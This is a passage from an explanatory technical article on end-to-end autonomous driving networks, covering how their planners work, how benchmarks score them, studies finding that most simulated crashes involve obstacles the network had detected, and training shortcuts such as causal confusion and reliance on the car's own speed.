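# Explaining the plans of end-to-end driving models, and why a model can detect an obstacle yet plan a collision

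## What is an end-to-end driving model, and what does it mean for it to detect something?

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that takes in camera images and the car's speed and recent motion, and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers train the whole network together, so an error in the path leads to adjustments throughout the network, including in the layers that process the pixels. Many of these models also have side outputs that list the cars, pedestrians and lane lines around the vehicle. Developers display these objects as boxes and the path as a line on the same screen.

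Suppose a car has stopped in the lane ahead. The driving software puts a box around it in the right place, with a high confidence score, and plans a path straight through the box. In older software this would point to a bug in the planning code, but an end-to-end model may have no such bug. Different branches of its network produce the box and the path, and nothing guarantees that the path branch used the features that produced the box.

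### From camera images to a planned path

Two models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, show the usual layout. Both are outdated as driving systems: *UniTeD* (2026) reports a score of 45.8 out of 100 for UniAD on a simulated driving test, compared with 87.3 for the newer model. Researchers still study them because their code is public and their intermediate outputs are easy to inspect.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the simpler of the two models. An image network first turns the pictures from six cameras into features, which are numbers that summarise what each patch of the image contains. A second module projects these onto the ground to form bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, a map of 200 by 200 cells around the car with 256 numbers in each cell. Labels such as "car" are not stored in these cells and come one step later, from 300 agent tokens. A token (the papers also say "query") is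 a vector, here of 256 numbers, that stands for one possible object. Each token gathers information from the BEV map, and a small decoder called the perception head converts it into a position, a class and a heading, which give the box on the screen. Map tokens represent lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings in the same way. A motion-forecasting head then turns each agent token into several possible future paths, with a probability for each.

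The planner starts from one more token, the ego token, which stands for the car itself. An operation known as attention compares it with every agent token, gives each agent a weight, and mixes the agents' contents into the ego token in proportion. In simplified form:

new ego token = old ego token + Σ (weight of agent *i*) × (content of agent *i*), with the weights summing to 1

This yields 256 numbers for the car's relation to other agents. A second round of attention, over the map tokens, yields 256 more for the car's relation to the map. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) treats these 512 numbers together as VAD's planning representation. A small network takes them as input, along with a navigation command (left, right or straight on) and, optionally, the ego status, which is the car's speed and recent motion. It outputs six points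 covering the next three seconds.

The last stage receives only those 512 numbers, the command and the ego status. The stopped car can therefore change the planned path only if it affects those numbers, and its attention weight can be close to zero even when it is directly in the way. Each object's predicted position does enter the calculation, but as a code that helps set the weights. The "map" half also carries traces of other cars, because the second round of attention starts from an ego token that the first round has already changed.

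Jiang and colleagues also trained VAD without the attention between the ego token and the agents. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, the average collision rate rose from 0.22 to 0.26 per cent. Without the attention to the map, it rose to 0.29 per cent. They take this as support for both links, and the results are consistent with that. Still, a planner with no direct access to the agent tokens avoided nearly every collision, which probably reflects how easy the test is as much as how good the planner is. In *iPad*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) put the share of trivial straight driving in nuScenes at about 75 per cent.

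*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) presents UniAD, which has more stages. Separate modules track objects from frame to frame, segment the map, forecast motion, and forecast occupancy, meaning which patches of ground each object will cover. The planner takes the ego token after it has interacted with the other agents' tokens, then lets it attend directly to the BEV features. The planner can therefore also get information about the scene without going through the object tokens.

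UniAD also corrects its plan while driving. One term in an optimiser pushes the path away from cells that the occupancy module marks as occupied, and another pulls it back towards the original plan. In Hu and colleagues' test, this step cut the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39 to 1.05 per cent, while the distance from the human driver's path grew slightly, from 1.76 to 1.81 metres. Here a perception output does affect the path, but the optimiser weighs it against staying close to the original plan, so the path can still cross an occupied cell if the second term is strong enough.

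### What the training rewards

Training adds up several errors into one number, the loss, and adjusts the network to lower it. The central term is imitation. For each recorded scene, the training program compares the planned points with the points where the human driver actually went:

imitation loss = (1/T) × Σ |planned point at time *t* − driven point at time *t*|

The perception heads have their own losses. The program pairs each predicted object with one that human annotators marked, then penalises errors in position, size, heading and class. VAD's total loss is a weighted sum of map, motion and imitation losses plus three planning constraints, for collisions, road boundaries and lane direction. Such a sum doesn't require the path to depend on the predicted boxes, because the detection terms shrink when the boxes are good and the imitation term shrinks when the path resembles the human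 one, whatever the path is based on.

VAD's collision constraint is the only loss term that links the planned path to the objects the model reports. At each planned point, it finds the nearest forecast object, ignoring any with a confidence below 0.5, and adds a penalty if the gap is under 1.5 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise. For example, a plan that passes a car at a sideways distance of 1 metre incurs a penalty of 0.5. VAD applies this constraint only during training, so on the road nothing stops it from planning a path that crosses the bounding box of an object it has detected.

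An ablation by Hu and colleagues suggests that perception heads contribute little to planning unless they are connected to the planner. A network with a planner and no perception tasks had an average collision rate of 0.773 per cent. Adding separate heads for every task on shared features raised the rate to 0.941 per cent, while UniAD's arrangement, in which each stage passes its tokens to the next, lowered it to 0.430 per cent. This is one experiment on one dataset, but it fits the architecture, since the improvement came from connecting the object tokens to the planner.

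Many newer models add a reinforcement learning stage. The model proposes several paths for a scene, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes the common offline form, which works from recordings of real drives and can therefore score paths that no human drove.

### How researchers score a plan

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded images and outputs a path, but the car never follows it. The usual measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between each planned point and the human driver's position at that moment. On nuScenes, VAD's ADE is 0.72 metres and UniAD's is 1.03. Papers also report the collision rate, which is how often the car's outline would overlap a recorded road user if the car followed the planned path.

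ADE scores a plan by its distance from the path one driver chose. If that driver went around a stopped car, a plan to wait behind it scores badly, while a plan that goes around but clips the car's mirror can score well. In *WOD-E2E*, a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) make the general criticism that such metrics ignore that several paths can be right. A model's error can also fall without any new information from its cameras. When Jiang and colleagues gave VAD the ego status, its error fell from 0.72 to 0.37 metres. They kept those results separate from their main ones to avoid rewarding a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the recorded answer without being the reason for it.

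Most current results come from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark that sits between an open-loop test and a full simulation. A simulated car follows the plan for four seconds while all other road users replay their recorded motion. As *S2Planner* (2026) stresses, nobody queries the planner again during those seconds. The plan moves the car, but the model never sees where that led. For each scene NAVSIM computes the PDM score (named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner):

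PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC means no at-fault collision, and DAC means staying on the drivable area. EP is progress along the route, C is comfort, and TTC (time to collision) is 0 if at any step the car would soon hit something at its present speed and heading. A plan with an EP of 0.9 and perfect marks on everything else scores (4.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or about 0.96. If the same plan runs into the stopped car, NC is 0, which makes the whole score 0. Benchmark tables show the average score multiplied by 100.

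The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score, EPDMS, which adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied factors, and lane keeping and a further comfort measure to the weighted average (*SparseDriveV2*, 2026). A plan loses nothing for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). The standard test set is called navtest. A harder one, navhard, also starts the model from rendered situations that its own plan might have led to. Scoring on navhard multiplies the score of each real frame by the average score of those follow-ups, which is one reason navhard results look so low (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, *Seeing Is Not Steering*, 2026).

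A collision cancels the rest of a scene's score, so a few centimetres can decide the result. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew six plans per scene from the same model. In 1.18 per cent of scenes, the best and worst plans lay within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points. Using the right answer to pick the best of the six plans raised average scores by 0.90 to 1.34 points, so published scores that rely on this method aren't comparable with those that don't.

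In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the model's plan, and the model then plans again from the new view. Mistakes therefore accumulate, and other cars may react to what the car does. The usual closed-loop test is Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes through 44 kinds of situation in the CARLA simulator.

AUROC measures how well a warning score separates plans that fail from plans that succeed. It is the probability that a random failed plan has a higher score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

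### One path, many candidates, or a language model

UniAD and VAD compute a single path for a given command. A second family of models scores many candidate paths and follows the best one. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 700,000 recorded trajectories and grouped them into a fixed vocabulary of up to 8,192 paths. Before training, the researchers simulated each path in every training scene, using the annotated positions of all objects, and recorded outcomes such as whether it would collide or leave the road. The network learns to predict these outcomes from sensor data alone. When driving, it combines its predicted sub-scores with a small bonus for resembling human driving and picks the path with the best combined score.

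This planner's closest equivalent to a collision check is a prediction by the network. The planner rejects the path through the stopped car only if the network gives that path a poor collision score, and the boxes from the perception head aren't used to compute the score. Li and colleagues also tried an explicit check on an older scoring planner, VADv2, by filtering its candidate paths using a perception network's outputs. The PDM score rose from 79.7 to 79.9, while Hydra-MDP with a vocabulary of the same size scored 82.6.

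A fixed vocabulary cannot contain every useful path. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (GTRS; Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds 100 new candidates from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a path step by step. On navhard, picking one of these candidates at random scored 25.6, while letting the trained scorer choose among them scored 36.7. The full system, an ensemble of six scorers, reached 49.4 and won the NAVSIM v2 challenge.

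Guo and colleagues' iPad goes further and builds perception around the candidate paths. It proposes a set of paths, looks up image features at the corners of the car along each one, refines the paths, and repeats. For each candidate, its auxiliary head forecasts the first road user that the path would hit and the first that it would come dangerously close to, rather than trying to find every object. What iPad detects therefore depends on the path it is evaluating. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a network pretrained on video, and trains its candidates on simulated trajectories as well as the one the human drove.

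Vision-language-action (VLA) models start from a large model trained on images and text, and some write out reasoning before giving a trajectory. AutoVLA produces the trajectory as a string of action tokens, much as a chatbot produces words, while ReCogDrive passes the language model's features to a diffusion planner. When Fu and colleagues replaced the diffusion planner with one that regresses a single path, keeping the rest fixed, the PDM score fell by 5.9 points. It fell by 13.5 points when they used a discrete vocabulary of actions instead. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the smaller ReCogDrive's score from 86.36 to 90.71.

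No kind leads everywhere in late 2026, and the gaps are small:

- On the first version of NAVSIM, Fu and colleagues' own VLA model reaches 91.27 under their common protocol, and the five best earlier models lie within 0.83 points of one another. *EponaX* (2026) reports a world-action model, which learns to predict how the scene will develop as well as where to drive, 1.2 points above one of those five. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8.
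- On the second version, the comparison in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) has planners with a world model on top at 89.9. The best conventional planner there gets 87.5, the best VLA model 86.8 and humans 97.9.
- On navhard, Jain and colleagues reach 51.8 by adding a trained path scorer and a memory of the previous plan to Drive-JEPA, which gets 41.2 alone.
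- In closed loop on Bench2Drive, *UniTeD*, which refines objects and plan together in one diffusion process, has 87.3. The VLA models that Fu and colleagues collected have published scores between 74 and 78.

World-model planners and candidate scorers appear to perform slightly better than VLA models on NAVSIM, and the gap is larger in closed-loop tests. A one-point difference between papers means little because evaluation settings vary.

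### The object list in a modular stack

Older driving software is modular, as was most industrial driving software as of 2023, according to Hu and colleagues. A perception program lists objects with their position, size, heading and speed. A separate planning program receives that list and searches for a path that avoids everything on it. If the planned path runs through a stopped car, an engineer can read the list to find which program is at fault. It is the planner if the car is listed and perception if it is missing. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that end-to-end models lose these interfaces, which let engineers test each module by itself.

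The planner has no access to anything the list omits, and any error in the list is passed on to it. Even a perfect list doesn't guarantee good driving. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tested planners that receive the true state of the scene and no camera images, and the best scored 87.88 on NAVSIM, which the leading camera-based models now exceed. In Li and colleagues' Hydra-MDP comparison, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had the true objects but scored only 94.6 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 98.4 for their best single network, although they warn that the benchmark's version of PDM-Closed may contain errors. There is therefore a real case for end-to-end training, but it removes the point at which someone could read what information the planner had received.

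### Three meanings of "detect"

Without that list, "the model detected the car" can mean three things, each of which needs a different test: the perception head outputs the car, the car can be read out of the network's internal features, or the plan depends on the car.

An object is **reported** when the perception head outputs it, shown as a box on the screen, with enough confidence and close enough to its true position. Whether an object counts as reported depends on the confidence threshold. A head with 300 tokens always has some low-confidence candidates, and a stricter threshold can turn a detected car into a missed one. Heads also miss many objects. UniAD's tracker had a recall of 0.467 on nuScenes, so it failed to report more than half of the annotated objects, many of them presumably distant or hidden.

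An object is **decodable** if a small classifier, called a probe, can recover it from the driving model's latent features, the numbers inside the network. Researchers freeze the driving model and train the probe on those features. A stopped car may be easy to recover from VAD's BEV features but hard to recover from the 512 numbers that reach the planning head, in which case the information was lost between the two. Recovering the car from the 512 numbers is stronger evidence of detection, but it only shows that a probe can find the car there. The planning head has its own weights and may use other directions in the same numbers, for instance because the driving car's current speed already predicts the recorded path well.

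An object is **used** if the plan changes when the object changes and everything else stays fixed. Only an intervention can establish this, such as removing a car from the image or altering the features that encode it. Use is a matter of degree, since the path may shift by three metres or by three centimetres. It also doesn't make the plan safe, because a plan can change in response to a car and still hit it.

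In practice, these do not always occur together, and which one is missing varies. Hu and colleagues describe a scene where UniAD's tracker failed to report objects but the planned path was still reasonable. That could be luck, or the planner may have used information in the BEV features that the tracker missed. Jain and colleagues make a similar distinction for models that put scene facts into words, asking whether a stated fact is right, whether it changes the path, and whether the change improves the score. In their experiments, two trained components that received such facts as input showed no detectable benefit from them.

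Evaluations that count collisions with detected objects use the first meaning, since a box is easy to record and compare with a crash. A high count therefore shows that the perception head had reported the obstacles, but not whether information about them reached the planner's features or whether the plan would have been different on an empty road.

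## How often do these models hit things they had detected?

Two studies have counted these collisions directly, and in both the perception head had detected most of the objects involved. The share was about 96 per cent in simulated emergencies and 71 to 85 per cent in a test on recorded drives. The studies define "detected" and "collision" differently, and neither percentage is enough to show that planning is the weak point.

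### Simulated emergencies

The higher figure comes from *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026), which tested SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. SparseDrive works with object and map tokens instead of a full BEV map. DiffusionDrive generates several candidate paths by diffusion and follows the one it scores highest. Both models drove in NeuroNCAP (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and renders new camera images as the car moves. Its scenarios, inspired by European crash-safety tests, put another vehicle on a collision course, standing in the lane, coming head-on or approaching from the side.

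For each run, Seyam and colleagues counted the other vehicle as detected if the model's perception head picked it up at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres (a recall of at least 0.5). They used the same detections that the planner receives, with no extra confidence threshold. By this rule, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9 per cent of its collisions and SparseDrive in 95.8 per cent.

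For DiffusionDrive they also give the results by scenario, as shares of all runs:

| Scenario | Detected, crashed | Detected, no crash | Missed, crashed | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Frontal | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive usually avoided a stationary vehicle but hit an oncoming one more than half the time. It crashed in half of the side-scenario runs, even though its average recall was highest in those scenarios, at 0.915.

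The exact cut-off matters little. When Seyam and colleagues moved it from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of collisions that involved a detected obstacle fell from 97.8 to 89.3 per cent for DiffusionDrive and from 97.0 to 92.5 per cent for SparseDrive. DiffusionDrive's recall rose from 0.84 beyond 15 metres to 0.91 within 15 metres, so detection did not generally fail at the last moment. The researchers conclude that planning is the bottleneck, and retrain only the planner.

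### Recorded drives

The second count is in an appendix to *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a network that warns of collisions. It covers UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and a similar model, GenAD, on nuScenes recordings. The test was open-loop, so no car crashed, even in simulation. Between 7.4 and 8.1 per cent of plans counted as collisions, meaning they would have brought the car within one metre of a recorded object in the next three seconds. Most of these were probably near misses, because the average rates were below 0.3 per cent on the models' own collision measures, which require the outlines of the car and the object to overlap.

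For each one, Xiong and colleagues took the first object that the plan came too close to and looked for it among the model's detections at the moment of planning. They kept detections with a confidence of at least 0.2 and, starting with the most confident, matched each to the nearest unmatched object whose centre was within two metres. Cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles were treated as one class, so a truck that the model had labelled as a car still counted as detected.

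| Model | Collisions | Object undetected | Object detected | Object type not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 376 | 10.6% | 85.1% | 4.3% |
| VAD | 463 | 20.7% | 70.8% | 8.4% |
| GenAD | 457 | 12.7% | 81.8% | 5.5% |
| SparseDrive | 445 | 13.0% | 80.4% | 6.5% |

The last column covers things like debris, which the nuScenes detection test doesn't score.

The GenAD and UniAD rows need caution. The public version of GenAD labels every truck, bus and trailer as a car, and its undetected share would be 32.4 per cent if the detected class had to be correct. For UniAD, Xiong and colleagues left out 1,369 of 6,019 frames because the model was tracking no vehicle in them. A missed vehicle is most likely in those frames, so UniAD's true undetected share may be higher than 10.6 per cent.

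Xiong and colleagues distinguish three causes: the model misses the object, it detects the object but forecasts its motion wrongly, or it gets both right and still plans badly. Their count combines the last two, so the 71 to 85 per cent includes cases where the perception head detected a car but the model then predicted the wrong position for it.

SparseDrive is the only model in both studies, with a detected share of 95.8 per cent in one and 80.4 per cent in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests. NeuroNCAP stages one conspicuous vehicle, while the nuScenes count includes every kind of object that a plan came near and requires a match in one particular frame.

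### What a high share proves

Suppose a car meets 1,000 obstacles and its perception head detects 990 of them. The car crashes into 99 of the detected obstacles (10 per cent) and 5 of the 10 it missed (50 per cent). Detected obstacles then account for 99 of the 104 crashes, or 95.2 per cent, which is almost exactly the figure for DiffusionDrive. Yet the car in this example is five times as likely to hit an obstacle it missed as one it detected.

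In general, if *d* is the share of obstacles detected, *p* the crash rate for detected obstacles and *q* the crash rate for missed ones, then:

detected share of crashes = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *q*)

When *d* is close to 1, the result is close to 1 for almost any *p* and *q*, so learning how much detection matters requires comparing *p* with *q*.

In the DiffusionDrive table, the model crashed in 29.9 per cent of all runs where it had detected the other vehicle and 17.4 per cent of those where it had missed it. This overall comparison is misleading because most of the misses happened in stationary scenarios, where crashes were rare anyway. In frontal scenarios, the model crashed less often after a detection (55.7 per cent) than after a miss (78.9 per cent). There were no misses in side scenarios, so the same comparison can't be made there.

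Even the frontal comparison is weak evidence. Misses made up only 5.7 per cent of frontal runs, and NeuroNCAP's standard set has five frontal scenes, each repeated with small variations, so one difficult scene could account for the difference. The detection label also depends partly on the outcome, because recall is higher at close range and a car that is about to crash spends more time there than one that stopped early. Xiong and colleagues list only the collisions, so their figures can't be used for this comparison.

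DiffusionDrive crashed in 29.0 per cent of all runs, and in 1.2 per cent of all runs it crashed after missing the vehicle. If perfect detection had prevented every crash that followed a miss, the rate would still have been 27.8 per cent. The 95.9 per cent therefore shows that finding more of the vehicles would have prevented few crashes in these scenarios, but not whether the detections were accurate enough to plan with. Even true object positions aren't enough for every planner. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a learned planner that received them succeeded in only 56.8 per cent of test events.

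### When is a detection good enough?

A planner can hit a car that was detected in the right place if the car's estimated speed is wrong. Suppose a car has stopped 20 metres ahead, and the perception head reports its position correctly but gives it a speed of 5 metres per second. The forecast then puts it 35 metres ahead after three seconds. A plan to drive 24 metres in that time seems to leave a gap of 11 metres, but it hits the stopped car. Both studies would count this as a collision with a detected object, because neither checks the estimated speed.

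Errors in position can also matter. Xiong and colleagues count a box as a detection even if it is two metres too far away, and a plan to stop one metre behind that box would end in a crash. Seyam and colleagues don't state how close a box had to be to count as a detection. The standard nuScenes evaluation has separate scores for errors in position, size, heading and speed (*DriveMamba*, 2026), but neither count uses them.

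Such a box should count as detected if the question is whether the network registered the object at all, but not if the count is meant to show that the planner is at fault, because the plan may have been reasonable given the wrong information. A fairer test of the planner is to compare the plan with the model's own boxes and forecasts. Xiong and colleagues ran this check by applying their one-metre rule to each model's predictions. In 45 to 61 per cent of the collisions, depending on the model, the check found a conflict between the plan and an object the model had reported.

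In the other half, the object was missing from the outputs, in the wrong place or forecast to move out of the way. The model may have reported some of these objects with low confidence, since for three of the four models this check ignored anything below 0.5. In simulation, UniAD also placed a nearby object at the wrong distance in one case and apparently treated a stationary object as moving in another.

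A car can also detect a vehicle and still be unable to avoid it by simply braking. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a simple rule in NeuroNCAP that brakes whenever UniAD's detections show something in a corridor in front of the car. In stationary scenarios, the car crashed in 9.6 per cent of runs with this rule, compared with 87.8 per cent with UniAD's own planner, or 34.8 per cent with the planner's optimiser switched on. UniAD's detections were therefore good enough to avoid most of the stationary vehicles, but its planner failed to use them. In frontal and side scenarios, though, the car crashed every time with the braking rule. Xiong and colleagues explain that a vehicle from the side may not enter the corridor until it is too late, and that an oncoming one may approach too fast for the car to stop after detecting it.

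Detections can also drop out, since a recall of 0.5 allows the perception head to lose the vehicle half of the time. In older modular systems, even a short gap can lead to a crash. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash in which Apollo, a modular driving system, detected a pedestrian, lost them for a few frames, and planned a new path that ignored them. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it could no longer stop. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a rule-based controller that lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway braked late and crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. Such gaps probably explain only a small part of the NeuroNCAP result, because the detected share stays near 90 per cent even when the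 required recall is raised to 0.7.

The best-documented real crash of this kind also involved a modular system. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until it was too late to avoid her. The board named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticised the software's design. Either count above would probably treat this as a collision with a detected object, although the system had only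 her position right. Investigators used the system's object list to establish what it had detected.

### How the simulator changes the count

Some simulated crashes happen because the other cars can't react. In log replay, which NAVSIM also uses, the car behind can hit the tested car if it drives more slowly than the original car did.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how common this is. They ran UniAD, VAD and two other models through 55 reconstructed nuScenes scenes, once with log replay and once with traffic that brakes for obstacles. A crash counted as the tested car's fault unless that car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The totals below are for 656 pairs of runs with the same scene and starting conditions:

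| Collisions | Log replay | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tested car at fault | 113 | 139 |
| Tested car not at fault | 195 | 9 |

Under log replay, most crashes weren't the tested car's fault, and 98 per cent of those were rear-end collisions. The tested car had braked hard before only 6 per cent of them. Almost all the not-at-fault crashes disappeared once the other cars could brake. At-fault crashes rose slightly, but that could be due to chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues haven't tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real traffic, so the second column may not show the true rate.

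Models with cameras on all sides may well detect the car behind them, and in any count based on detection, a rear-end crash would then count as a planning failure after a successful detection. NeuroNCAP is less exposed to this problem because its staged vehicles come from the front or the side. But they don't react to the tested car, so some of the side crashes might not have happened if a human had been driving the other vehicle.

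Scripted scenarios can have a similar effect. In one scenario type in the benchmark used by *CoSel* (2026), a pedestrian runs along the lane behind the car and hits it if it slows down. Of the 44 collisions the paper lists for its basic planner, 17 came from behind and 8 happened while the car was standing still. The moving car drove into someone in only 19.

The rendered images are another source of error. When Li, Zhao and colleagues fed UniAD images from NeuroNCAP's renderer in place of the real ones, its detection score fell from 0.380 to 0.125. Most of the loss was in pedestrians, but the score for vehicles also fell, from 0.415 to 0.238. The planned path moved by 0.80 metres on average, with the same scene and camera positions. Seyam and colleagues still measured high recall for the staged vehicle, so the poor images didn't usually prevent its detection. They may have affected the planner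 in ways that aren't visible in the detection boxes, and some of the crashes might not occur with a real camera.

### Ordinary driving

Crash rates and causes are both different in ordinary driving than in staged emergencies. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, ran a camera-only model called Latent TransFuser through 3,625 five-second scenes rebuilt from ordinary drives. The car left the road or caused a collision in 103 of them, and only 11 of those were collisions. Most of the failures were perception errors, in which the path crossed the road edge by a few decimetres at a place where the model's own map still showed road. Shu and colleagues don't report how many of the 11 collisions involved a detected vehicle.

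For the reasoning VLA model Alpamayo-1.5, the collision rate depended strongly on the choice of scenes. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the model on simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle in its lane. They measured detection with a probe, so "detected" here means that the obstacle could be decoded from the model, not that the model reported it. The probe distinguished scenes with an obstacle from identical scenes without one almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths hit the obstacle. On 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object near the car's path, the collision rate was 2.5 per cent. Most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, which the car did not need to brake for.

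Missed objects still cause crashes. *FlowR2A* (2026) shows four typical failures of a recent planner on the navtest set. In one, the planner collides with a vehicle that came into view only partway through the planned path and that the perception network missed. The paper names perception coverage and the step that chooses among candidate paths as the model's two main limits.

None of these figures comes from cars in public use. A comparable count for a deployed end-to-end system would require the manufacturer's frame-by-frame records of what the network detected and what path it planned before each crash.

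## Why would a planner ignore an obstacle the network has detected?

A network learns to put a box around a stopped car because one part of its training rewards detecting it. A different part of training determines whether the planner uses that detection, and the planner can do well on that part without using it.

Training on the perception loss makes the network put enough information into the BEV features or object tokens for the perception head to find the car, so the car can be decoded from them. This loss doesn't depend on the planner's weights, so it is the same whether the planner uses the car's features or multiplies them by zero.

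Only the planning losses change the planner's weights. Take a weight that multiplies *z*, a feature equal to 1 when a stopped car is ahead and 0 otherwise. With a squared-error loss, training changes this weight in proportion to:

average over all frames of (planning error × *z*)

VAD uses the absolute error, so the average includes the sign of each error instead of its size. Either way, the average is large only if the planner consistently errs in the same direction in frames with a stopped car ahead. Often another input already predicts the driver's path in those frames, so the average is close to zero and the weight barely changes. In a queue at a red light, for instance, the car's own speed of zero is enough to predict that it will stay still.

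*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows a similar effect on a toy problem, in which a small network had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the horizontal position alone could separate them, the network ignored the vertical position. After the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal position was no longer enough, the network learned to use both. The task was classification, where examples the network already gets right contribute almost nothing to training, so the parallel with planning a path is only approximate.

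An end-to-end driving network can hold information that a different planner would use. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) gave UniAD's perception outputs to a textbook path-search planner. That planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 simulated runs where UniAD's own planner had hit a car.

### A car approaching a stopped vehicle

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a vehicle has stopped 25 metres ahead in its lane. The human driver brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared and stops after 20 metres, 5 metres short of the vehicle. A planner that keeps the current speed puts its last point 30 metres ahead, so its path hits the vehicle after 2.5 seconds.

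After *t* seconds the two paths are 1.25 × *t*² metres apart. Over six points from 0.5 to 3 seconds, the gap averages 4.7 metres, which is a large error for one frame. But suppose the driver is about to brake for a stopped vehicle in only 50 of 10,000 training frames, and continuing with the current motion is right in the rest. Ignoring stopped vehicles then adds only 4.7 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.024 metres, to the average error. VAD's published error of 0.72 metres is thirty times as large. VAD's collision penalty would increase the loss on those 50 frames, but they would still make up only 0.5% of the training set.

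The planner learns little about reacting to a stopped vehicle from frames recorded after the driver starts braking. By then the ego status includes the deceleration, and extrapolating from it gives nearly the right path without any information about the stopped vehicle. The planner can learn to react mainly from the frames just before braking begins.

When this planner controls the car, it keeps repeating its error. Because it didn't brake, the car is still moving at 10 metres per second half a second later, and the planner again predicts from the ego status that the car will carry on. The recordings contain hardly any examples of what to do from there, since human drivers have braked by that point. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful.

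### Causal confusion and the copycat problem

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described this failure before the current driving models existed. It gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The images show the road and the dashboard, but for one network the dashboard is covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but the one trained with the dashboard visible learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

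The brake indicator light comes on because the driver brakes, but the network has mistaken it for a cause of braking. In de Haan and colleagues' formal account, only some inputs cause the expert's action. Others correlate with it because those inputs and the expert's action both depend on the previous state and the previous action. The correlation can break down once the network is driving, because the previous action is then the network's own rather than the expert's.

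The typical symptom is that extra information improves a network's predictions but worsens its driving. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than the same network without them. When driving, the network with this history averaged 6.49 collisions and the one without it averaged 3.38, although results varied widely between runs.

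Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, identified the most common form, the copycat problem, in which the network learns to repeat the expert's previous action. In their example, a car is waiting at a red light. A policy that repeats its last action matches the recording at every step except when the light turns green, but if it drives the car, it never sets off. They expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can work out the previous action from what it sees.

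To test this, they trained imitators on six simulated robots and measured how well the last nine actions predicted the next one. In all six cases, the imitator was more predictable than its expert. For a hopping robot, the imitator's prediction error was one-eighth as large as the expert's. The more predictable an imitator was relative to its expert, the worse it tended to perform.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes an "inertia problem" in simulated driving. The model received its current speed as an input. Because a stopped car in the training data nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, the model learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and it had trouble moving again after a stop. The same reliance on current speed can make a moving car keep going when it should brake for a stopped vehicle.

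### Planners that barely need their cameras

Ego status is the best-studied shortcut in end-to-end driving. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a planner that uses no cameras. Its 21 inputs are the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and the navigation command. Three layers of weights turn them into a three-second path.

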